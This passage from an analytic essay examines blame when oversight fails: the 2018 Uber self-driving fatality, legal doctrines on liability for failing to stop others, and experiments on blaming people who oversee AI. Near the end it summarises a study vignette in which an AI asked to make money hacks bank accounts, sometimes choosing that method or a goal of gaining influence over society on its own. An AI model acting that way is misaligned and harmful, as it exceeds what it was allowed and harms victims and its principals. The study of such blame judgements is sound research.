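| One operator watched the road and recorded events | Two operators, with the driver responsible only for watching and taking over |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed cabin recordings | Cameras alert the driver, and notify a supervisor, when the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes were off | Both stay on, because Uber changed the frequency of its own radar |
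| The software delayed emergency braking and would not brake just to soften a crash | Uber gradually removed the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |
| The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager | An independent safety department with experienced leaders |

A company can improve its procedures after an accident without having been negligent before it. But the table shows that Uber was able to make these changes, and that most of them did not depend on knowing about this crash.

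The NTSB's members voted on a statement of probable cause that began with Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because of her phone. It then listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasized Uber's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, as reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

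Both descriptions rest on the same facts. The formal statement treats the last failure as the cause and the earlier ones as contributing to it, which is a choice of presentation. It would be equally true to say that the cause was Uber's reliance on a single unsupervised person to do something people do badly, and that the operator's use of her phone contributed. Although the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, readers looking for someone to blame are still likely to start with whoever the statement lists first.

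### Who faced charges

In the days after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but she would not rule out charges against Vasquez, the backup driver. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal (2019).

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had previously worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a possible conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the Uber corporation. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. It is therefore unclear how she weighed the decision to remove the second operator, or whether she considered charging any individual manager. In the same letter, she recommended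 that the Tempe police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*).

The NTSB had covered the disabled brakes in a preliminary report in 2018, but it didn't publish its full findings about Uber's oversight until more than eight months after Polk's letter.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Her offence was an "undesignated" felony, meaning a court could reclassify it as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

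Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Meyer, 2019), after the state's governor had suspended its permission to test there. However, only Vasquez was prosecuted and convicted.

Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone depends on which part of Elish's definition matters more. She fits fairly well if the term is for people who absorb blame that others should share, but not if it is for people who could not have prevented the harm, because she probably could have. Before prosecutors charged Vasquez, Elish thought it reasonable to question whether anyone should have had such a job. The evidence on complacency supports Elish, but a person in a badly designed job still has some duties. An operator who put her phone away and still missed Herzberg after an hour of monotony would have had a much better excuse.

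### If the system failed, who answers for it?

Critics worry that system explanations can leave nobody answerable. If Vasquez looked away because Uber designed her job badly, then perhaps the managers designed it badly because they faced competition and had little guidance from regulators. Each person can blame someone else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called a version of this the problem of many hands. Elish reports that Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example, because so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell which individuals were responsible. The worry applies to some extent to Reason's theory, since he held that a decision can create a latent condition without being mistaken.

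There is also a moral objection. Herzberg's family could reasonably feel that "inadequate safety culture" is a poor answer to the question of who let her die, because a culture can't explain itself, apologise or lose its job.

Defenders of the system approach can reply that a good system explanation is specific. The left-hand column of the table above lists decisions and neglected duties that people at Uber could have corrected. Reason pointed out that organisations can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong, while the exact form of an operator's mistake is often hard to foresee. After removing the second operator, the managers had about five months to notice that nobody was checking on the remaining one. On the path model, this makes the case for blaming them stronger in one respect than the case for blaming Vasquez, because even an attentive driver had only seconds to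 act.

The reply works only if an inquiry examines particular decisions. It should record who approved each one, what they knew at the time, and whether they had the money and authority to choose differently. Some of these people will have good answers. The engineers who switched off Volvo's automatic braking had a technical reason, though they would still have to explain why they did not replace the protection they removed. An inquiry can do this without excusing Vasquez, because it can find both that she broke an important rule and that her managers failed to enforce it.

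The NTSB only partly met this standard. Because its mandate is to prevent future accidents, it had good reason to describe removing the second operator as the company's decision. But people make a company's decisions, and a prosecutor, a court or Uber's own board could have asked who approved this one and why.

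## When does the law punish people for failing to stop others?

Courts punish people for failing to stop others mainly when the defendant's position gave her both the duty and the power to intervene. The rules differ on how much she must have known. Sanctions are uncommon under most of these rules, and where legislators have made it easier to convict, the sentences have mostly been light.

In English and American law, a passer-by who smells something sharp at the warehouse and walks on generally commits no offence. A supervisor, an executive or a parent may have a legal duty to do more. The main rules differ as follows:

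| Who may face a penalty | What they must have known | What they must have been able to do | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military commanders, in international law | That their troops were committing crimes, or enough that they should have known | Control the troops and take reasonable measures against the crimes | Long sentences are possible, but convictions are rare |
| Civilian superiors, in international law | The same, or clear information that they consciously disregarded | The same, for activities under their control | Convictions are rare |
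| American food and drug executives | Nothing about the particular violation | Prevent or correct the violation | Few prosecutions, mostly ending in fines or probation |
| Directors and officers of Delaware companies | That they were neglecting their duty of oversight | Set up a reporting system and respond to warnings | Most lawsuits fail or settle |
| Senior managers in British finance | Nothing specific, though their knowledge affects what was reasonable | Take reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Occasional fines |
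| South Korean executives | Generally, that required safety measures were missing | Provide a working safety system | Mostly suspended prison sentences |
| American parents and school staff | Varies by state and offence | Take steps that would have protected the victims | Prison for some parents, but few convictions of staff |

### Commanders and their troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, his troops killed tens of thousands of civilians. After the war, an American military commission tried him for failing to control his troops and so permitting their atrocities. Prosecutors did not charge him with ordering the killings. The commission sentenced him to death, and in February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. The majority held in *In re Yamashita* that a commander must take appropriate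 measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners.

Justice Frank Murphy dissented, partly because nobody had charged Yamashita with even knowing about the crimes. He also pointed out that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and control over his troops, and were now condemning him for lacking that control.

Later rules on command responsibility, the name lawyers give this form of liability, deal with both objections. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, allows the court to convict a military commander if:

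1. forces under her effective control committed crimes that fall within the court's jurisdiction;
2. they did so as a result of her failure to control them properly;
3. she knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known;
4. she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the proper authorities.

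A different knowledge test applies to civilian superiors, such as ministers or company executives. They must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, which is close to wilful blindness. A colonel who never reads her patrol reports could be held criminally responsible for crimes she would have learned about from them, but a minister who carelessly fails to request similar reports probably could not. For civilian superiors, the crimes must also have concerned activities under their control.

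The usual justification for this difference is that commanders lead armed people and have military discipline, a chain of reports and the power to give orders, while civilian superiors often have none of these. The argument is weaker for a civilian who runs a prison or a security force, since she may have as much information and control as many officers do.

### What a distant commander could have done

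The fourth condition decided the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led an armed movement. In 2002 he sent troops to the Central African Republic to support its president. The troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, its first conviction for command responsibility, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two on 8 June 2018.

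Bemba had set up an inquiry, put a few soldiers on trial for minor looting, and written to a United Nations representative. The trial judges thought these efforts were grossly inadequate and that he mainly wanted to protect his movement's reputation. The appeal majority found several errors in their reasoning. The trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate crimes in another country, or his claim that he had asked that country's authorities to investigate. They had also relied too heavily on his motives, since an inquiry might be adequate even if the commander ordered it to protect his reputation.

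More broadly, the majority said that a commander doesn't have to take every possible measure. Judges have to consider which measures were available and proportionate at the time, given what he knew or should have known about the crimes. They can't simply list the crimes and the other things he could have done, then conclude that he did too little. This requirement usefully guards against hindsight bias, since it's easy after a warehouse fire, for example, to think of another check the supervisor might have made.

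The two dissenting judges thought the majority had given too little weight to the trial judges' findings of fact. Critics also worried that commanders could send troops abroad and then use the distance as an excuse. Distance limits what a commander can do after a crime, but he can foresee this, so he can be expected to arrange reports and discipline before the troops leave. Adams similarly made himself unable to meet his friend by staying at home until it was too late, though he did so on purpose.

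### A fine for rats in a warehouse

In the United States, an executive can be guilty of a food or drug offence without knowing about it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found evidence of rats in its Baltimore warehouse, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him. Park consulted the company's lawyer, who told him the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was dealing with the problem. When inspectors returned, they still found evidence of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

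The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Park* (1975). The majority held that executives with authority over food safety must look for and correct violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors have to prove that an executive's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct a violation, but not that she intended it, knew about it or carelessly ignored it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

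If an executive presents evidence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she could have prevented it. This defense follows "blame implies can", but it is narrow. Trusting the vice-president did not make Park powerless, because he had the authority to send someone else to Baltimore. In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart complained that the jury instructions were circular, because they told jurors to convict Park if he was responsible but didn't explain what would make him responsible.

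The strongest argument for the doctrine is that customers can't inspect a warehouse, and without the doctrine, executives who can inspect it could avoid liability by knowing little about it. The objection is that it allows punishment without fault. This objection is easy to dismiss when the punishment is a $250 fine, but courts have sometimes imposed prison sentences. In 2015, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter were each sentenced to three months in prison after salmonella in their company's eggs made many people ill. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and an appeals court upheld the sentences the following year. Such prosecutions are uncommon, and prison sentences are even rarer.

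### Directors who don't watch and bankers who don't check

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose judges are much more reluctant to hold a director personally liable. The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), followed illegal payments to doctors by a health-care company's employees. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. They can be liable if they completely fail to set one up or consciously ignore what they learn from it, but not for carelessness alone.

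In the McDonald's case of January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended this duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. An officer's duty normally covers only the officer's own area of responsibility. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, McDonald's head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster allowed the claim to proceed past its first challenge. On 1 March, he dismissed the shareholders' claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings.

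In these civil lawsuits, shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Allen himself described the theory as possibly the hardest in company law for a plaintiff to win on. Cases that survive early challenges tend to settle. Boeing's directors settled one for $237.5 million in 2021, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX. Boeing received that sum from insurers, not from the directors accused of failing to oversee the company.

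British legislators tried to make individual duties clearer after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have needed a written statement of what they are responsible for, and the government later extended the system to most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can discipline the manager in charge of that area, but only if they prove that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. (Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the system began.)

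Regulators have rarely penalised senior managers for failures of oversight. One exception is Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank. In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023, a regulator fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the supplier that ran the new system. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

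The written statements could help a supervisor as well as expose her to blame. If her statement covers storage in three buildings, she can use it to show her employer in advance that the job is impossible. But the statement doesn't give her access or more staff, so regulators have to consider what she could reasonably have done as well as what she signed.

### South Korea's law on deaths at work

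In December 2018, a conveyor belt at a South Korean power station killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old employed by a subcontractor. Prosecutors charged the head of the company that owned the plant, but the courts acquitted him because he had not known about the specific danger at the conveyor. Campaigners argued that such ignorance protected executives while site managers took the blame. In January 2021, legislators passed the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect a year later for workplaces with at least 50 employees and in January 2024 for those with five or more.

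Executives with overall responsibility for a business must:

- set up a safety system with enough staff and money;
- prevent an accident from happening again;
- carry out safety orders from the government;
- make sure that the business follows safety laws.

If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (several hundred thousand pounds), or both. The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won. Prosecutors still have to link the executive's failure to the death, and courts have generally required that she knew she was not meeting her safety duties, but she need not have known about the particular machine that killed someone. If the act applied to the warehouse, prosecutors could examine why the site manager cancelled the second evening round, even if she had never heard of the shelf.

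Courts began convicting executives in April 2023. The head of a construction company received a suspended sentence, so he would go to prison only if he reoffended. Later that month, a court sent the head of Korea Steel, which had a history of safety violations, to prison for a year after a heavy plate killed a subcontractor's worker. The heaviest sentence of the act's first four years came in September 2025, when a trial court sentenced the chief executive of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years over a June 2024 factory fire that killed 23 people.

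The Aricell case was exceptional. South Korea's National Assembly Research Service reviewed 1,252 cases in August 2025 and found that about 73% were still under investigation. Among the few that had reached a verdict, courts acquitted about 11% of defendants, compared with 3% in ordinary criminal cases. They suspended about 86% of prison sentences, compared with 37% in ordinary cases. The average prison term was just over a year.

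The act has led to convictions, but it is harder to tell whether it has saved lives. In accidents the labour ministry investigated, deaths at work fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023 and 589 in 2024. They rose slightly in the first nine months of 2025, to 457 from 443 a year earlier. Fewer building projects could explain some of the fall, since construction is especially dangerous. A better test would compare workplaces with just over and just under 50 employees in the years before 2024, when the act covered only the larger ones.

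### Parents who supplied the gun

American prosecutors have recently tried several people for failing to stop a school shooter. These few verdicts do not measure public opinion, because jurors decide whether prosecutors have proved a specific offence beyond reasonable doubt and may have to acquit someone whose conduct they despise. Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and states define offences differently.

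Jennifer and James Crumbley's 15-year-old son killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan in November 2021. His parents had bought him a gun. Staff found disturbing drawings by him before the shooting, but his parents did not take him home. In 2023, the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected their argument that he alone was responsible for the killings and allowed their trials to go ahead. According to Michigan Public (2023), the judges reasoned that the murders would not have happened if the couple had not bought the gun or had taken him home. Courthouse News reports that the court also found them "actively involved" in leaving his mental health untreated.

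Separate juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, and each received 10 to 15 years in prison. Court TV's *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley’s convictions* reports that a judge denied them new trials in June 2025, although prosecutors had not disclosed agreements with two former school employees. The convictions still stood in September 2026, when CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review* covered a ruling on their son's sentence.

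Jennifer Crumbley argues on appeal that she had no legal duty to prevent her son from deliberately committing crimes. Her lawyer also says there was no evidence that she knew of any specific dangerous tendencies in her son, according to CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*. He objects that prosecutors charged the son as an adult while charging his mother with failing to control a child. His complaint about consistency is fair, but a teenager can be guilty of murder and still need an adult to keep him away from guns.

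In Georgia, Colin Gray gave his son an AR-15-style rifle for Christmas and left it unsecured, despite warnings that the boy was a danger to others. In September 2024 his son, then 14, killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School. A jury convicted Gray on 27 counts in March 2026, making him the first parent of a school shooter convicted of murder, according to *His son was just sentenced to life without parole* (Levenson, Rosales and Sayers, 2026). Second-degree murder in Georgia can be based on criminal negligence towards a child, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Gray wanted anyone to die.

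At the sentencing in July 2026, Judge Nicholas Primm said nobody had accused Gray of knowing about his son's plan, as KIRO 7's *Apalachee school shooting* reports. But he listed things Gray could have done, such as getting his son counselling or removing the ammunition from the house. Gray already owned gun locks. Primm said any of these steps would have saved the four victims, though nobody can be that certain about counselling. He sentenced Gray to 15 years. Prosecutors had wanted 80, while the defence had proposed 20, half of it in custody, according to WSB-TV's *Apalachee school shooting*. Gray's lawyer argued that the boy had hidden his intentions, and plans to appeal.

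All three parents had days or months to act, in their own homes. They had also helped provide the weapon, so their convictions are weak evidence about how courts would treat a parent who only failed to notice a problem.

Staff at the Oxford school had seen the drawings too, but in 2024 a Michigan appeals court upheld their immunity from the families' lawsuits. People suing public employees in Michigan typically have to prove gross negligence (Michigan Public, 2024). The school district later agreed to pay two of the students' families $500,000 each.

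### An assistant principal with the power to search

Ebony Parker was an assistant principal at Richneck Elementary School in Newport News, Virginia. On 6 January 2023, staff repeatedly warned her that a six-year-old might have a gun. He later shot his teacher, Abby Zwerner, who survived. Parker had not supplied the gun, so her case was more purely about failing to stop someone else.

School rules allowed only an administrator or a security officer to search a pupil. The security officer was at another school that day, and prosecutors said Parker had not told the principal. When a counsellor asked for permission to search the boy, Parker refused. Prosecutors told the jury that she was the only person in the building who knew of the danger and had the authority to act, according to WTVR's *Virginia Classroom Shooting*. If that is true, she met both of the path model's conditions for blame.

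Parker gave a more sympathetic account in a recorded interview. She said that she had been unable to leave her office because of testing, that a reading specialist had searched the boy's backpack and found nothing, and that his mother was coming to check the rest. Her lawyer called her decision a lapse of judgment that looked wrong only in hindsight. He also argued that the teachers who suspected a gun should have separated the boy from his classmates, though the school's rules prevented those teachers from searching him.

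The jury never decided between these accounts, because Judge Rebecca Robinson dismissed all eight counts of felony child neglect on 21 May 2026, the fourth day of the trial. She ruled that the alleged conduct "is not a crime" (quoted in CBS News' *Judge dismisses charges against ex-school official accused of neglect*) and that Virginia's legislature would have to make it one. A different jury had already awarded Zwerner $10 million against Parker in a civil case, and that verdict was under appeal when WVTF's *Judge dismisses case against former Richneck Elementary assistant principal* (2026) appeared.

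A narrower duty led to a different result elsewhere in Virginia. In October 2026, a court convicted the director of a daycare centre in Henrico County of failing to report suspected child abuse (Thompson, 2026, *Henrico daycare director found guilty of failing to report suspected child abuse*). State law requires childcare staff to report such suspicions. Proving that someone failed to make a required report is much easier than proving that a bad decision about a search amounted to neglect. But a report does not ensure that anyone acts on the warning.

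### Police officers outside the classroom

Scot Peterson was the armed officer at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, when a former student killed 17 people there in February 2018. Peterson stayed outside the building. Prosecutors charged him with child neglect, which required them to argue that a police officer was a "caregiver" under Florida law. His lawyers said he couldn't tell where the shots came from because of echoes. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2023.

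The police response in Uvalde, Texas, led to similar charges. On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School. Nearly 400 officers responded, but only two have faced criminal charges. One of them, Adrian Gonzales, had taught a course on responding to shooters two months earlier. Prosecutors said Gonzales abandoned this training by not trying to stop the gunman before he entered the school.

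Gonzales said he never saw the gunman. His lawyers pointed out that three other officers had seen the gunman outside and had not fired, and that Gonzales was among the first to enter the hallway (CBS News, *Former Uvalde school police officer Adrian Gonzales acquitted of all charges*). They also called Gonzales a scapegoat for a failure involving hundreds of officers. On 21 January 2026, after about seven hours of deliberation, jurors acquitted him of all 29 counts, one for each child killed or injured (KSAT, *‘I’m just thankful’*, 2026).

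The jurors may have thought that Gonzales had too little time or information, that he did enough, or that it was unfair to single him out, but the verdict doesn't show which. Only the first explanation would fit the finding that people excuse overseers who clearly could not have prevented the harm. The third doesn't bear on his guilt, because an officer can be guilty of neglect even if hundreds of others are too.

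The other defendant, former school police chief Pete Arredondo, can't easily claim that he had only a few seconds, because officers waited about 77 minutes before they stormed the classroom. The indictment alleges that he ordered officers to wait for a specialist team, evacuated other rooms first and tried to negotiate while victims were dying, according to América TeVé's *Exjefe de policía escolar de Uvalde pierde intento de desechar cargos criminales*. He has pleaded not guilty to ten counts and says that the gunman created the danger.

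Arredondo's trial will begin in Corpus Christi on 22 February 2027. WHIO's *Former Uvalde school police chief set to appear in court* reports that he says he did not consider himself the incident commander, although investigators concluded that he was. He wants 19 federal border agents to testify that they acted on their own training and that he did not cause them to wait. If jurors believe that, they may doubt that he had effective control over the response.

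## How much are people blamed for the errors of AI systems they oversee?

People hold an overseer much more responsible for an AI system's error if she had a formal chance to stop it than if the system ran without her. How good that chance was seems to matter less. The studies differ on how much of the blame people place on the machine and on the organisation that installed it.

Suppose the warehouse company buys software that checks camera images of the shelves. The supervisor is "in the loop" if the software can't clear a shelf for the night until she approves. She is "on the loop" if it clears shelves by itself but she can intervene, and "out of the loop" if she has no part once it is running. Scholars and regulators have strongly emphasized the difference between being in the loop and being on it.

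### A nurse and a triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two online experiments. Participants read about a hospital that uses an AI triage system to decide which patients need treatment first. The system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

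In the first experiment, 260 people each read one version of the story. They gave the nurse about the same responsibility whether she was in the loop or on the loop, and far less when she was out of the loop. The difference was larger than d = 1.39, more than three times the average gap that Yeung and colleagues found between acts and omissions. Responsibility ratings for the IT staff and the board also changed when the nurse was out of the loop (d above 0.73), but hardly differed between the other two versions. The AI's rating stayed about the same in all three.

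Surprisingly, being on the loop did not help the nurse. A nurse in the loop approves the wrong priority, while a nurse on the loop only fails to correct it, so omission bias should have lowered her rating. This may be because she had a duty to patients in both versions, and Haidt and Baron found a smaller gap between acts and omissions in roles with more responsibility. Participants may also have thought both nurses made the same mistake of not noticing that the patient was seriously ill.

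The large drop for the nurse out of the loop is hard to interpret because she loses both her duty to check the system and her ability to correct it. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered to participants. The ratings were also of moral responsibility, and those don't always match ratings of blame.

### What "track and trace" requires

An operator can be in the loop and still have very little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, repeat the example of someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The two philosophers were writing about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and several governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions:

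- Tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

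A system can produce good results and still fail the tracking condition. In one of the paper's examples, software learns to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would therefore label a husky in snow as a wolf. A triage system could fail similarly if it learned to classify patients as urgent when they arrive by ambulance. It would be right on most days, but it would give low priority to a man with a heart attack whose wife had driven him to the hospital. A nurse would treat him first because he is in danger, but the system would not be responding to that reason.

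The tracing condition extends the tracing account of culpable ignorance from one person to several. For example, a pilot should check in advance that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty. If a flaw he couldn't have discovered prevents him from doing his duty, responsibility may trace back to the designers or inspectors he relied on.

Tracing fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding. The philosophers imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its commanders will answer for it, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They call the result a responsibility gap, because it would be unfair to hold anyone fully responsible for the harm. A hospital could create the same gap if its IT staff knew about the ambulance problem but expected the nurses to catch it. The nurses would expect to answer for mistakes but wouldn't know about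 the problem.

These conditions don't specify whose reasons a system should track or how reliably it must track them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. They also acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control while its owners use it for bad ends.

### A design failure adds blame higher up

The second triage experiment, with 520 participants, combined the three loop arrangements with a system that either met or failed the track-and-trace conditions. When the system failed them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but there was no significant change in how responsible they held the nurse or the AI.

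The effect on the IT staff and the board was fairly small, although the abstract calls it pronounced. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in the IT staff's ratings and 3% in the board's, after allowing for the other factors. These are d values of roughly 0.3 and 0.4, much smaller than the effect of taking the nurse out of the loop. The sample was probably large enough to detect a moderate reduction for the nurse too.

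So the board could not protect itself completely from blame by putting a nurse beside a badly designed system. But the nurse wasn't blamed any less either, and on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, she may deserve less blame. If nobody had told her about the system's limits and she had no way to discover them, responsibility should trace back to the people who left her in that position.

Participants may have thought that the nurse could have caught the mistake by looking at the patient, whatever was wrong with the software. If so, they were right not to excuse her. Or they may have judged her by her position and given little thought to what she could have noticed, as people seem to have done with Robyn, the driver of the partially automated car. In a talk announced by Bauer (2026) in *Talk*, the philosopher Markus Kneer raises the possibility that people's wish to punish someone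 makes them insensitive to responsibility gaps. A version in which the patient showed no visible symptoms would help separate these explanations, because the nurse could not then have noticed the mistake.

### How the overseers of a drone judged themselves

In *Don't blame me*, the 274 participants were the overseers. Each watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. About 30 seconds into each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signaled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

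A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. This left participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among them. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

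People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and felt they had caused less and known less. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so the difference came from having a choice at all. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. Ratings of the AI differed between people with one option and people with six, although the paper's abstract reports no such difference.

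None of the participants could have saved the last drone, but people with two or more options felt more responsible than people with one, perhaps because they could imagine having chosen better. However, the group with one option also made better decisions in the earlier rounds, so they may have felt less responsible because they had probably crashed fewer drones.

These ratings measure self-blame, and other people might judge the same overseers differently. An overseer given only one option could still formally reject it, and participants occasionally did. Observers could hold that ability against the overseer, as they did with the unusable manual modes in the experiments by Arnestad and colleagues. An overseer who only confirms a machine's recommendation might therefore feel little responsibility for an accident and still get much of the blame. Researchers could test this by showing other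 people recordings of the drone sessions and asking them how much they blame the overseer.

The drone study also found that giving people fewer options improved their decisions only when it left them no choice. They did no better with two options than with six. In this task, the arrangement in which the overseer contributed least prevented the most crashes, which is awkward for anyone who wants human oversight to make a system safer.

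### Human and machine drivers

Earlier experiments on shared control compared human and machine drivers directly. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to monitor the first and intervene after an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. The pairings included a human monitoring a machine, as with Tesla's Autopilot, and a machine monitoring a human, as with a safety system that takes over in an emergency.

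Every story ended with the death of a pedestrian. In some, the main driver was on a safe course and the overseer wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the overseer did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility, which the researchers combined because the answers hardly differed. For machines, they also combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer. Their statistical model for the second study implies these averages:

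| Arrangement | Overseer wrongly intervenes: main driver | Overseer wrongly intervenes: overseer | Overseer fails to intervene: main driver | Overseer fails to intervene: overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human oversees | 22 | 83 | 60 | 70 |
| Human drives, machine oversees | 24 | 78 | 73 | 49 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, and it made no significant difference whether the driver was human. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. A human who failed to correct a machine received an average blame rating of 70, compared with 49 for a machine that failed to correct a human. Participants blamed the human almost as much for overseeing the car as for driving it, which received an average rating of 73.

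People seem to have blamed the machine less when a human was in the car. In the same study, a fully autonomous car that hit a pedestrian received a blame rating of about 76, compared with 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. Participants did not think the machines were less competent than the humans, so low expectations don't explain the difference. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would underreact to faulty software in cars with shared control, and so put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix it. This would create the kind of moral crumple zone Elish describes.

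"Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" supports its finding with the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry, and a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for it. The rumour shows how readily people look for fault in a human, but one case can't show how common this is. The difference in blame disappeared in the paper's third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it may depend on both the human and the car having made a clear mistake.

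Research since then has produced mixed results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes caused by either a human or a machine driver, and blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. They judged each driver alone, so no human could share the machine's blame. But the lack of a human to blame can't fully explain the difference, because Awad and colleagues found no such difference when only one driver had made a mistake. Later, in three studies with 628 people, Meier and colleagues found no sign that blame for breaking a norm depended on whether the wrongdoer was human. However, the humans and machines in those studies acted independently, whereas Robyn supervised her car in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues.

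### Overruling a machine and trusting it

Doctors who use AI to read scans can make both of the mistakes in the driving stories. Overruling a correct warning is like swerving into the pedestrian, and accepting a false all-clear is like doing nothing. The human overseer's average was 83 for the wrong intervention and 70 for failing to intervene, which suggests that people might judge a doctor more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for trusting a mistaken one.

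That is only an analogy. A doctor has years of training, usually has more than a few seconds to decide, and can often order another test. People may expect her to find what the software missed and blame her more for trusting it. The software also leaves a record. If it marked a shadow on a scan and the doctor dismissed it, a patient's lawyer can show the jury the mark. This could count against her, as a documented risk seems to have counted against the auditors in Reffett's study.

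A 2025 study by Qiao and others found fairly similar judgments of cause and blame for humans and AI systems in healthcare, according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). A better test of how people blame overseers would keep the patient and the diagnosis the same, and vary only whether the software was right and whether the doctor followed it.

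### When the AI chooses how to do the job

Carro and Lagnado's own experiments concern AI systems with more freedom than a triage tool. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to hack the accounts. In another, the user only asks for money and the AI chooses the method. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal, because it wants more influence over society. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated blame from 0 to 100:

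| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

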